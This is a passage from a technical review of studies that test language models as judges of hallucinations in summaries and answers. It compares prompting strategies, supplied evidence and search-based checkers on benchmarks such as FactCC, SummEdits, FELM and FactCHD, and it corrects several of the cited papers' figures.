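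Two examples raised code-davinci-002's scores on SummEval by 10 to 16 points in all three forms. The researchers read its output and found that it often failed to follow the instruction without examples. It was also very sensitive to wording. Across three phrasings of the zero-shot question, its sentence-by-sentence score on SummEval averaged 65.0% with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, compared with 84.9% and 2.0 points for text-davinci-003. The examples seem to have given code-davinci-002 information about the task that text-davinci-003 could get from the instruction alone.

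Examples had mixed effects on judges that could follow the instruction. They raised text-davinci-003's direct score by 3.1 points on SummEval but lowered it by 6.9 on XSumSota. Adding more examples did not steadily improve results. Xu and colleagues left examples out because they found that examples could introduce bias and didn't help consistently.

Newer models show a similar split. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) tested judges with and without one example on FRANK, a benchmark of news summaries. The example raised balanced accuracy from 66.1% to 71.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.0% to 77.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking mode off. GPT-4.1 stayed at 75.2%, GPT-5 and o3 each fell by about a point, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 2.5 points. The judges had to name the type of error as well as detect it, so the example may have helped the weaker ones mainly by clarifying a complicated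 answer format.

### Five kinds of prompt on 150 summaries

The second study, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), tested 17 language models on much simpler material. It used 150 pairs of a news article and a summary sentence from FactCC, a benchmark that creates errors with mechanical rules. In 125 of the sentences, a rule had changed a date, name, number or pronoun, or inserted a negation. The other 25 had no errors.

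They used five groups of prompts:

- Zero-shot prompts, in three wordings.
- Few-shot prompts, with one, two or three examples.
- Chain-of-thought prompts.
- Answer-then-evidence prompts, in which the judge gives its verdict first and its evidence afterwards.
- Persona prompts, which assign the judge the role of a journalist checking a text before publication.

The table gives balanced accuracy for four of the judges, averaged over the prompts in each group. Claude v1.3 was Anthropic's largest model at the time.

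| Judge | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Persona | Chain-of-thought | Answer, then evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 66.3 | 85.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.3 | 82.9 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Claude v1.3 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 72.0 | 79.7 | 77.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.3 | 78.4 | 62.4 | 85.5 | 76.8 |

No single strategy was best for all four models. GPT-4 did best with the plain instruction, Claude with examples, text-davinci-003 with chain-of-thought, and GPT-3.5-turbo with the verdict first. There were so few sound summaries that one extra false alarm on a given prompt lowers a model's score by two points, so GPT-3.5-turbo's best result could be due to chance.

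The groups also overlap, since the chain-of-thought group includes prompts with examples, and the persona group includes prompts with examples and with chain-of-thought. Every group except zero-shot builds on the best of the three zero-shot wordings, while the zero-shot column averages over all three. This gives the other groups a small advantage, which makes GPT-4's losses more striking.

With an answer-then-evidence prompt, a language model writes its evidence after its verdict, so the evidence can't change the verdict. Written reasoning therefore can't explain GPT-4's fall from 91.3% to 78.0% with this prompt. The longer instruction may have led to worse verdicts, or the replies may have been harder to score because Laban and colleagues extracted the verdicts by pattern matching.

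The journalist persona hurt performance the most, lowering GPT-4's score by 25 points. It raised the scores of only four of the 17 models, and all four stayed below 58%, not far above chance.

Prompted models weren't the best option for these errors. Two small checkers trained for the task, SummaC and QAFactEval, reached 96.8% and 93.6%. Laban and colleagues suspected that both were overfitted to such simple errors, and both did much worse on harder benchmarks.

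### Which of the preprint's figures to use

The experiment tested twelve of the models with all five groups of prompts. Several sentences in the preprint contradict the table, so it is better to cite the numbers from the table.

| Comparison | What Laban and colleagues write | What their table shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adding examples | Helped 8 of 12 models | Helped 4 and hurt 8 |
| Answer-then-evidence against chain-of-thought | Better for 8 of 12 | Worse for 10 of 12 |
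| Persona prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo | Improved it | Lowered it from 84.3% to 75.1% |

The version published at EMNLP later that year, *SUMMEDITS* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), doesn't settle the matter, because it drops the FactCC experiment and uses one zero-shot prompt for every model. The prompt comparison appears only in the preprint.

A separate list in the preprint gives good reason to trust the table over the sentences. It shows each judge's accuracy on sound summaries and on each type of error, averaged over all prompts. Balanced accuracies calculated from that list match the averages of the rows above to within 0.1 points for all four judges. This check isn't conclusive, because it would not detect swapped column headings.

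Read this way, the results differ from the study's description of them. Examples lowered the scores of the 12 models by 1.3 points on average. Chain-of-thought raised the scores of eight of them, including Claude and text-davinci-003, and lowered GPT-4's by 5.6 points. The table does not support the claim that judges do better when they answer before giving evidence.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

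A yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck. Laban and colleagues had annotators read more than 3,600 explanations from 16 of the models, each for a hallucinated summary that the model had flagged.

In one of these cases, the article reports that the television judge Mary Berry announced "she" would leave a baking show, but the summary uses "he". GPT-4 identified the pronoun as the error. Alpaca, a small open-weight model, also flagged the summary, but its stated reason, that the article never mentions the announcement, was false.

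Nine of the 16 models gave a fully correct explanation less than 10% of the time. Only GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's Bard did so more than half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo was more accurate than Claude in its verdicts but produced only about half as many correct explanations. When text-davinci-003 failed, it often gave no explanation, whereas MPT-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model, was more likely to give a plausible but wrong one, which could mislead a reader.

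The judges also did poorly when Laban and colleagues told them to flag only one type of error in hallucinated summaries. The five types were equally common, so flagging every summary would give a precision of 20%. GPT-4, told to flag only swapped names, had a precision of 20.5% and a recall of 96%, which means it flagged nearly all the swapped names but most of the other errors too. Giving examples of the target error brought no consistent improvement.

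The published version also omits this audit but keeps a smaller one. On AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled news summaries, GPT-4 flagged 101 summaries that were labelled as sound, so all of them counted as false alarms. An annotator read GPT-4's explanations and found that 80 identified a real error, at least in part.

### SummEdits and its harder successor

Laban and colleagues built their own benchmark, SummEdits, because existing labels were unreliable. An annotator first confirms that a summary is sound. GPT-3.5-turbo then makes many small edits to it, and the same annotator decides whether each edit introduces an error. This is quick because the annotator has already read the document. The researchers discard borderline cases. The benchmark contains 6,348 summaries in ten domains, including Shakespeare scenes and sales calls.

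Unlike HaluEval's answers, the edits don't differ enough in length to reveal the labels. On average, they added 3.6 words to both sound and hallucinated versions, and removed 3.7 words from the sound ones and 3.4 from the hallucinated ones.

With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 91% for people. GPT-4's score rose to 88.9% when the researchers added the original, unedited summary to the prompt, which let it compare two short texts and look for the edit. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the part of a long document that a claim should match.

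Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, made the edits harder to spot. They had models replace a single phrase in each summary, then removed edits that simply changed a date or number or substituted an opposite. They scored models on both detecting the hallucinations and explaining them. Claude 3 Opus, the best of more than 20 models on the combined task, flagged 67% of the hallucinated summaries. Its explanations for those received 73% of the available credit, for a joint score of 0.49.

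Thorat and colleagues also sorted 350 faulty explanations by type. In 45.4%, the model pointed to an unrelated part of the text. In another 15.4%, it cited something the summary had left out, which isn't a hallucination. Models had improved a good deal since the 2023 audit, but they still often gave a wrong reason when they flagged a summary correctly.

### How much reasoning the task needs

The evidence is mixed for Chen and colleagues' explanation that checking summaries takes little reasoning. In its favour, GPT-4 did best on FactCC with a plain instruction, and it came close to human accuracy on SummEdits once it no longer had to search the document. But chain-of-thought helped most of the models on FactCC, even though the errors there were simple substitutions. Neither 2023 study focused on multi-hop items, where the judge has to combine several facts, and both came too early to test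 thinking mode.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding task in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. The judge model had to list every error in a summary, and a second model compared that list with one written by experts. The test set had 1,265 summaries, and the judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Their average F1 was 0.46 zero-shot, 0.54 with examples and 0.60 with chain-of-thought. Claude gained the most, with its recall rising from 0.26 to 0.67 while its precision fell from 0.78 to 0.66.

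Reasoning freely also worked better than splitting the summary into atomic facts and checking each one, a fixed procedure that averaged 0.55. Splitting up a summary is therefore not always better, at least when the judge can reason about the whole text and has to report every error it finds.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues then compared two ways of getting a verdict on the whole summary, both with chain-of-thought. Asking for a list of errors, and counting the summary as hallucinated if the list had any entries, gave a higher F1 than asking for a yes or no. They suggest that searching for every error makes the judge more thorough. However, about 80% of the benchmark's summaries are hallucinated, so flagging every summary would give an F1 of about 0.89. The judges' recall rose and their precision fell when they were asked for a list, so the list may simply have made them more likely to flag a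 summary.

In one of the two most common kinds of false alarm, the judge rejected a claim that follows from the document but isn't stated in it. Accepting such a claim takes an inference, so checking some summaries requires reasoning.

The judges most commonly missed details that were true but absent from the document, such as the correct name of an asteroid that the article had left unnamed. When annotators replaced these details with similar false ones, the judge caught 88.1% of the replacements. The document supported neither version, so the judge was evidently relying on its own knowledge, despite instructions to check the summary against the text.

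## FELM: reasoning and supplied evidence on natural errors

ChatGPT was instructed to write most of HaluEval's errors, and rules generated those in FactCC. *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on mistakes that ChatGPT made while answering questions. It compared a plain prompt with one that asked for reasoning and two that supplied different forms of evidence. All three additions helped GPT-4, and evidence helped it most. The two weaker judges never did much better than chance.

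### ChatGPT's own mistakes

FELM contains 847 ChatGPT answers, divided into 4,425 segments, most about a sentence long. The answers cover five domains: world knowledge, science and technology, writing and recommendation, mathematics, and reasoning. The reasoning items are mostly grade-school word problems, while the mathematics items involve harder algebra, counting and probability. Experts marked 785 segments (17.7%) as wrong, and a third of the answers contain at least one wrong segment.

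That share isn't typical of ChatGPT, because Chen and colleagues chose prompts likely to cause errors. Most of the mathematics and reasoning problems were ones that text-davinci-003 had got wrong, and some other prompts came from online lists of ChatGPT's failures.

The researchers first tried crowdworkers, who struggled with the task, and then used six experts, including some team members. Two experts checked each answer, searched the web for evidence and saved the links they relied on. The two agreed on 91.3% of segments overall but only 81.5% in world knowledge, so the world-knowledge labels are less certain.

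The experts also marked errors other than false statements. When a user asked for online Python courses, ChatGPT's list included *Python Crash Course*, which is a book. An expert marked that segment as wrong because it was irrelevant to the request. FELM's prompts cover only "factual errors", so a judge has little reason to flag a book that exists.

### Three judges, four prompts, two units

The judges were GPT-4 and ChatGPT, both in their March 2023 versions, and Vicuna-33B. Each received a question with a numbered list of segments and had to return the numbers of the wrong ones. There were four prompts:

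- A plain prompt.
- A chain-of-thought prompt.
- A prompt with the web addresses that the experts had saved, but not the pages themselves.
- A prompt with text from those pages. The researchers cut each page into chunks of 512 tokens and picked one with BM25, which counts matching keywords and gives rare ones more weight.

A URL can be informative by itself. When asked who was the first woman to receive a Ph.D. in computer science, ChatGPT named Barbara Liskov. The expert linked to the Wikipedia article on Mary Kenneth Keller, so the URL contains the right name.

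Chen and colleagues also ran each prompt on atomic claims. A model first extracted the claims from each segment, and the segment counted as wrong if the judge flagged any of them. Chen and colleagues left out mathematics and reasoning, where each step makes little sense without the earlier ones. Those two domains also have no saved links.

As in HaluEval, even the plain prompt contains a solved example, so the experiment has no zero-shot condition. The example is about the number of nuclear reactors in the world, and both of its segments are wrong.

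### GPT-4 improved with every addition

These are the F1 scores for finding wrong segments, with balanced accuracy in brackets:

| Judge | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Links | Text from the links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.4 (60.7) | 42.0 (63.7) | 45.0 (65.1) | 48.3 (67.1) |
| ChatGPT | 4.9 (49.7) | 3.8 (50.5) | 7.4 (50.6) | 15.7 (53.1) |
| Vicuna-33B | 28.9 (50.6) | 25.8 (49.0) | 27.7 (48.5) | 29.4 (50.6) |

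Flagging every segment would score 30.1 (50.0), so GPT-4 with the plain prompt did only a little better by F1. On whole answers, it scored 48.3 with the same prompt, slightly below the 50.0 for flagging every answer.

GPT-4 got better at telling wrong segments from sound ones, rather than just flagging more text. With the plain prompt, it caught 24% of the wrong segments and, as calculated from its precision, wrongly flagged 3.0% of the sound ones. Reasoning raised recall to 30% and links raised it to 33%, with almost no change in the false-positive rate. The text from the pages raised the false-positive rate to 5.0% and recall to 39%, which still left about three in five errors undetected.

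Evidence helped more than the table shows. Because mathematics and reasoning have no links, Chen and colleagues reused the plain-prompt scores for those domains in the two evidence columns. For the other three domains, their figures imply F1 scores of about 28 with the plain prompt, 34 with chain-of-thought, 44 with links and 50 with text.

### Why Vicuna's F1 is misleading

Neither Vicuna nor ChatGPT could tell wrong segments from sound ones, although Vicuna's plain F1 score was far higher (28.9 against 4.9). Vicuna flagged 73% of the wrong segments and 72% of the sound ones. Flagging segments at random gives a precision of about 17.7% however many are flagged, so F1 rises with the number of flags, reaching 30.1 when every segment is flagged.

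ChatGPT, by contrast, flagged only roughly 150 of the 4,425 segments with the plain prompt, and 23 of those contained errors. Its precision of 15.5% was slightly worse than picking segments at random.

Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did badly partly because models are worse at detecting their own errors. That may be true, but Vicuna was judging another model's errors and its balanced accuracy was also close to 50%, so lack of ability is enough to explain both results.

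### Reasoning and the strength of the judge

The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought helped GPT-4 and not ChatGPT because GPT-4 reasons better. The GPT-4 result is fairly solid, but the ChatGPT result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because ChatGPT flagged almost nothing. With chain-of-thought, its F1 fell from 4.9 to 3.8 and it caught about 16 of the 785 errors instead of 23. It also made about 40 false alarms instead of 125, so its balanced accuracy rose slightly.

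The prompt may also have limited the benefit of reasoning. The researchers asked for the "reasoning process for the segments with errors" and for no reasoning if every segment was correct, so a judge wrote out its reasoning only if it had already detected a possible error. They also capped replies at 100 tokens, and the reasoning in the solved example would use up more than half of that. In writing and recommendation, where an answer has about 12 segments on average, a judge couldn't have discussed more than a few of them.

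GPT-4's results by domain suggest that reasoning and evidence help with different errors. These are its F1 scores on segments:

| Domain | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Links | Text from the links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 51.9 | 63.8 | none | none |
| Mathematics | 38.1 | 38.4 | none | none |
| World knowledge | 40.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Science and technology | 19.7 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 34.7 |
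| Writing and recommendation | 22.3 | 26.2 | 46.5 | 52.2 |

On the grade-school problems, chain-of-thought raised recall from 47% to 60% and precision from 59% to 68%. A judge can check such a problem by redoing the arithmetic, which is easier when it writes out the steps. Chain-of-thought made no real difference on the harder mathematics, perhaps because GPT-4 couldn't solve many of those problems or because the token limit cut it short.

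The ten-point gain in world knowledge is more surprising, since reasoning adds no facts. GPT-4 probably had stored some of the relevant facts but didn't use them when it had to answer immediately. This may also be why chain-of-thought helped it here but hurt it on FactCC, where the article was in the prompt and GPT-4 only had to compare the claim with it.

In the writing and recommendation domain, evidence helped GPT-4 far more than reasoning did. Its F1 on whole answers was 30.5 with the plain prompt, 31.6 with chain-of-thought and 70.0 with text from web pages. With that text, it caught 28 of the 47 flawed answers, compared with 9 under the plain prompt, while false alarms rose only from 3 to 5. The sample is small, but the difference is large. The answers are full of details about particular books, courses and restaurants, which a judge may not know but can check against a web page. Chen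 and colleagues write that every method did badly in this domain because the answers are so long, but that is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 70.0.

The FELM experiments never combined reasoning with evidence. Using the text prompt in the three domains that have links, and chain-of-thought in the other two, would have given GPT-4 an overall F1 of about 51, compared with 48.3 in the table.

### Splitting segments into claims

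Judging claims instead of segments raised ChatGPT's F1 from 4.9 to 11.8 with the plain prompt and from 15.7 to 25.5 with supplied text. It lowered GPT-4's F1 from 35.4 to 33.1 with the plain prompt, from 48.3 to 46.0 with supplied text, and from 42.0 to 31.7 with chain-of-thought.

Splitting gives a judge more chances to flag each segment. ChatGPT had flagged far too few segments. With text in the prompt, splitting doubled its recall from 10% to 20% and hardly changed its precision. GPT-4 had flagged sparingly, and its flags were usually right. With the plain prompt, splitting raised its recall by only 1.5 points and cut its precision from 64% to 46%, so its false alarms more than doubled.

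However, almost all of GPT-4's loss with the plain prompt came from writing and recommendation, where its F1 fell from 22.3 to 7.3. F1 rose from 19.7 to 28.8 in science and technology and fell by one point in world knowledge. With claims and chain-of-thought, GPT-4's balanced accuracy in writing and recommendation was only 42.4%. A score that far below chance suggests a fault in the procedure, such as claims matched to the wrong segments.

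Claims can also lose their context when an answer is split. One claim in FELM's solved example refers to "these reactors", which makes sense only alongside the previous claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) split answers into claims and had a model replace such references with full names and restore missing context. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence that strong judges do better without claim splitting.

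### A vote over nine answers

Self-consistency means sampling several chains of reasoning for the same item and taking the majority verdict. Chen and colleagues tried it with ChatGPT, using nine samples and the chain-of-thought prompt. F1 on whole answers rose from 11.0 to 23.1, compared with 15.6 for the plain prompt. They took this as evidence that voting greatly improves chain-of-thought.

The improvement is doubtful. Recall rose from 6.4% to 19.0%, but precision fell from 39.1% to 29.4%. Since 33.3% of all the answers contain an error, an answer that ChatGPT flagged after the vote was less likely to be wrong than one picked at random. F1 rose because voting made ChatGPT flag more answers, even though its choices were no better. On segments, F1 rose from 3.8 to 7.0, but ChatGPT still missed 96% of the errors. The researchers didn't try voting with GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show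 how much voting helps a judge that can already detect some errors.

### Evidence from the people who wrote the labels

FELM's evidence was unusually good because the links came from the same experts who labelled the segments, so a page normally contained the information that had decided the label. Retrieval only had to find the right chunk of the page. A judge that has to find its own evidence may do worse. *Efficient Dynamic Clustering-Based Document Compression for Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025), a later test of retrieval methods, reported balanced accuracies of 62.4% and 64.0% for two systems on FELM. GPT-4 with the experts' pages reached 67.1%, though the set-ups differ too much for a close comparison.

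Niwa and colleagues point out that the labels also have no dates. In the reactor example, a figure of 440 operating reactors counts as wrong because a Wikipedia article gave 410 as of May 2023. But the number changes as plants open and close, and the prompt doesn't specify a date. Testing a newer judge on FELM may therefore penalize it for using more recent facts.

Every error in FELM came from one version of ChatGPT, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might perform differently on another model's mistakes. FELM's questions also aren't especially hard. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a later collection of flawed answers, includes more questions that only specialists can check, and notes that such questions were not FELM's focus.

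The numbers in the study's tables are safer to cite than those in its prose. In the prose, Chen and colleagues say text from the links improved ChatGPT by 6.4 points and GPT-4 by 5.5, but the differences in the table are 10.8 and 12.9. They also say voting added 5.0 points on segments and 11.6 on answers, while the table has 3.2 and 12.1. Part of the prose gives the size of the dataset as 817 answers and 3,948 segments, so it may describe an earlier version. The table is more consistent, since its precision and recall figures give the same balanced accuracies for GPT-4 as those reported separately.

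### FELM with newer models

Goel, Schwartz and Qi also used FELM in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025). Their method uses no outside evidence. It collects ten new answers to each question from four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A judge then compares every sentence of the original answer with each new answer, and the method flags sentences that the new answers contradict.

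With Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, as the judge, this method reached an F1 of 49.2 and a balanced accuracy of 69.8% on FELM's segments. Both figures are slightly higher than GPT-4's with text from the links, which surprised Goel and colleagues. But they copied GPT-4's scores from the 2023 paper, and the models that supplied the fresh answers were about two years newer. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the method and how much to progress in models, or whether chain-of-thought or supplied evidence would still help a newer judge on these questions.

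Changing the judge made more difference than collecting more answers. Collecting twenty answers instead of ten raised F1 to 51.0. Using Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, with all the sentences read at once, raised F1 to 56.1 and balanced accuracy to 80.1%. This judge caught 87% of the wrong segments, more than twice as many as GPT-4 caught with the experts' pages. It also wrongly flagged about 26% of the correct segments, compared with 5% for GPT-4.

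Natural errors remained difficult for judges without evidence. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* tested six zero-shot judges on real conversations, and the best, Qwen-3-32B, had an F1 of 63.9. In *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), GPT-5-mini with reasoning had a sentence-level F1 of 69.1 when the prompt included evidence. Huang and Lane used 6,461 outputs from six human-labelled datasets and added material retrieved by GPT-5 where a dataset had no source text. Neither score is directly comparable with FELM's, because the share of errors differs.

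## Evidence the judge has to find: search-based checking

On FELM, the experts who labelled the answers also chose the web pages given to GPT-4. Judges that search for their own evidence still tend to do better than they do from memory. But they often treat whatever the search returns as true, and when the first search falls short, further searching hasn't reliably helped.

Search can also keep a model from overrating its own answers. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 judged its own answers to ambiguous questions. It rated 81% of them as correct from memory and 64% with search. Word overlap with reference answers gave a score of 0.63, close to the rating with search.

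### One false answer, step by step

*FactCHD* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a false answer by ChatGPT. When asked who Afonso II's mother was, ChatGPT called him the third king of Portugal and named Queen Urraca of Castile as his mother. Urraca was his wife, and his mother was Dulce of Barcelona.

A search-based checker typically splits a reply into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, writes search queries, selects passages, judges each claim and combines the verdicts. Any of these steps can introduce an error.

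The reply claims that Afonso was the third king of Portugal, which is true, and that Urraca was his mother, which is false. If the splitter drops the second claim, the checker approves a false answer. The splitter can also pass on text that makes no factual claim. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker, VERIFY, that handles this by sorting the pieces by type and leaving out questions and disclaimers.

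Splitting a text into smaller pieces doesn't always improve checking. Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, compared ChatGPT's scores for short generated paragraphs with human judgments. The correlation was 0.53 when ChatGPT judged each paragraph whole and 0.68 when it judged the sentences separately. It fell to 0.45 when ChatGPT judged even smaller atomic claims, perhaps because the splitting introduced errors.

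If the splitter produces "His mother was Queen Urraca of Castile", a search engine can't identify whose mother is meant. Changing "his" to "Afonso's" isn't enough, because Portugal had six kings of that name. Guan and colleagues tested ChatGPT on sentences that depend on earlier ones. Its AUROC was 0.72 without the earlier text, 0.75 with it, and 0.80 when the sentence stood alone but had names in place of its pronouns.

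The wording of a query can bias the search towards the error. A query that repeats the claim, such as "Afonso II mother Urraca of Castile", is likely to favour pages that contain both names, and those will mostly be about the marriage. "Parents of Afonso II of Portugal" is safer. VERIFY revises its query over five rounds, and the model reads the latest search results before each revision.

The checker then has to choose which passages the judge will read. Some facts are harder to find than others. In Guan and colleagues' tests, the score for finding the needed evidence among ten passages was 0.58 for claims about people and 0.43 for claims that depended on a number. Later searches can also push out evidence the judge needed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a system whose judge reads at most eight passages, so adding a new one can mean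 dropping another.

For the Afonso question, the search returned an encyclopedia entry naming his parents as King Sancho I and Queen Dulcia, daughter of the count of Barcelona. Given this entry, ChatGPT rejected the answer. A smaller model, which Chen and colleagues had trained to detect hallucinations but which had no search results, accepted the answer with the explanation that the evidence supported it. The correct answer would have been harder to check against the entry, because the judge would have had to recognize "Dulce" and "Dulcia" as the same person.

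A judge can even read the evidence correctly and still return the wrong verdict. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' test was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence that contradicts this, and the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found that no passage supported the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

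The last step combines the verdicts on individual claims into one for the whole reply. Under a strict rule, the Afonso reply fails because one of its claims is false. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues instead calculate a score by adding the number of unsupported claims to half the number of undecidable ones, then dividing the sum by the square root of the number of claims checked. Using the square root keeps the many other claims in a long reply from diluting its errors. At the same 10% error rate, a reply with one unsupported claim in ten scores 0.32, while a reply with ten in a hundred scores 1.0.

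### Irrelevant and false passages

Guan and colleagues gave two judges, ChatGPT (March 2023 version) and Flan-T5, the same claims with different evidence. The claims came from two datasets based on Wikipedia. FEVER's writers altered sentences from articles, while FM2's claims come from a game where players try to fool one another. About half the claims in each dataset are true. The table gives accuracy in percent.

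| Evidence in the prompt | ChatGPT, FEVER | Flan-T5, FEVER | ChatGPT, FM2 | Flan-T5, FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 74.4 | 66.7 | 59.5 |
| The right passage | 94.4 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 87.3 |
| Ten random passages | 61.5 | 64.8 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| The right passage among random ones | 91.5 | 92.6 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
| Ten found by BM25 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Ten found by Contriever | 92.8 | 93.8 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
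| One false sentence | 24.0 | 9.4 | 28.2 | 3.4 |
| The false sentence and the right passage | 58.9 | 48.1 | 43.7 | 29.9 |

Irrelevant text lowers accuracy most when the search has missed the relevant passage. Giving ChatGPT ten random passages instead of none lowered its accuracy on FEVER by 20 points, perhaps because it took the lack of support as a sign that a claim was false. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect with real references that a database lookup failed to find. But when the right passage was among the random ones, ChatGPT lost only 3 points on FEVER and 5 on FM2, compared with having that passage alone.

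The quality of the search mattered most for the harder claims, those in FM2. On FEVER, ChatGPT scored within 2 points of what it achieved with the right passage when it used Contriever, a neural search model that compares meanings. On FM2, the gap was 9 points with Contriever and 19 with BM25, which matches keywords. With BM25, ChatGPT scored only 2.6 points higher on FM2 than it did with no retrieved passages.

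To make the false evidence, the researchers had ChatGPT write a sentence that contradicted each true claim or agreed with each false one. As the judge, ChatGPT then followed this sentence about three times in four, and Flan-T5 more than nine times in ten. Adding the right passage raised ChatGPT's accuracy to 58.9% on FEVER, not far above guessing, and to 43.7% on FM2, below guessing. The test is harsh because few real web pages contradict a claim so directly, and newer judges may be misled less often.

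Guan and colleagues also tested whether solved examples help a judge that already has retrieved passages. On sentences from generated paragraphs, five examples raised the correlation between the judge's scores and human judgments from 0.44 to 0.53 for text-davinci-003, lowered it from 0.66 to 0.60 for Flan-T5, and made little difference for ChatGPT. Examples also helped only some judges on the summaries from 2023.

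### Sources that look rigorous

Retrieved evidence can be wrong in less obvious ways. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on sources that described a sound method but reported impossible statistics.

Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one version, an analyst described a careful study of 2,400 accounts and reported 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size should give an interval from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The model then gave its own estimate, which Pradhan and Goley scored from 0, if it matched the average of the other sources, to 1, if it matched the analyst's figure.

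When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 discounted the impossible ones slightly more, scoring 0.72 and 0.64. Across all six models and three scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

When Pradhan and Goley showed the models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the problem with the confidence interval at least 95% of the time. However, they also criticized every valid message. The flaws in the other two scenarios took more expertise to recognize, and no model identified the one in the marketing scenario more than 23% of the time.

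In the chat, the models rarely used this ability. The five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the confidence interval in between 12% and 29% of their reasoning texts. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. Opus once called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and the analyst's figure "the most methodologically rigorous", then adopted it.

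Four of the models could run with thinking mode on or off, and in both settings they gave impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones. Thinking made three of the four more responsive to a source that described its method, whether or not its numbers made sense.

Pradhan and Goley then added instructions to check the statistics. They conclude that these produced only "blanket skepticism", but in their figures Opus and GPT-5.4 became somewhat more selective. A checklist of flaws to look for lowered Opus's score by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's by 0.22 and 0.04. The same checklist made Qwen3 32B trust the impossible statistics more. A real user also wouldn't know in advance which flaws to list.

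The experiment isn't a direct test of hallucination detection, because the researchers planted the sources and the models had to estimate a number rather than check a claim. A judge asked only to check claims may be more suspicious, but the reviews of single messages suggest that it would then doubt sound statistics too.

### Search compared with examples and training

*FactCHD* allows a rough comparison of search with other methods on one set of 6,960 questions and answers. ChatGPT wrote them from facts in databases and existing fact-checking datasets, and about half of the answers are false. These are F1 scores for detecting the false ones:

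| Judge | Instruction only | Four examples | Trained | With retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.8 | 61.0 | not run | 68.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 51.0 | 52.9 | not run | not run |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.8 | 30.3 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 28.8 | 35.1 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Alpaca 7B | 23.1 | 28.3 | 70.7 | 71.3 |

In the last column, GPT-3.5-turbo used a search engine. The other three are the trained versions, with five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 had selected.

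GPT-3.5-turbo gained 8 points from examples and another 8 from search, but even with search it scored little higher than the 67 or so that flagging every answer would get. Part of both gains may have come from flagging more answers. The low scores of the untrained open-weight models suggest they flagged very few answers.

Training helped the small models far more than examples did. They were trained on 51,383 items that ChatGPT had produced in the same way as the test items, so they may have learned quirks of its writing, as a detector trained on HaluEval can. However, Alpaca's score fell to 30.5 when the researchers trained it without the questions, which is evidence against a simple giveaway in the answers.

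The Wikipedia paragraphs raised each trained model's score by only about a point. Chen and colleagues suspected that the search was at fault, so they trained Alpaca with the facts that ChatGPT had used to write each item, and its score rose to 83.6. On questions that require several linked facts, Alpaca scored 63.3 without evidence, 67.3 with the paragraphs and 96.1 with the original facts. On comparisons, such as whether the Alps or the Pyrenees are higher, the original facts made almost no difference (69.9 and 70.5), so missing information was evidently not the problem there. The original facts are a best case, because ChatGPT wrote the answers from them.

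### SAFE and its human raters

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced the best-known search-based checker, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). SAFE uses a language model to split a response into individual facts, make each one self-contained and discard any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, the model writes a Google query and reads the results, five times by default, then decides whether the results support the fact.

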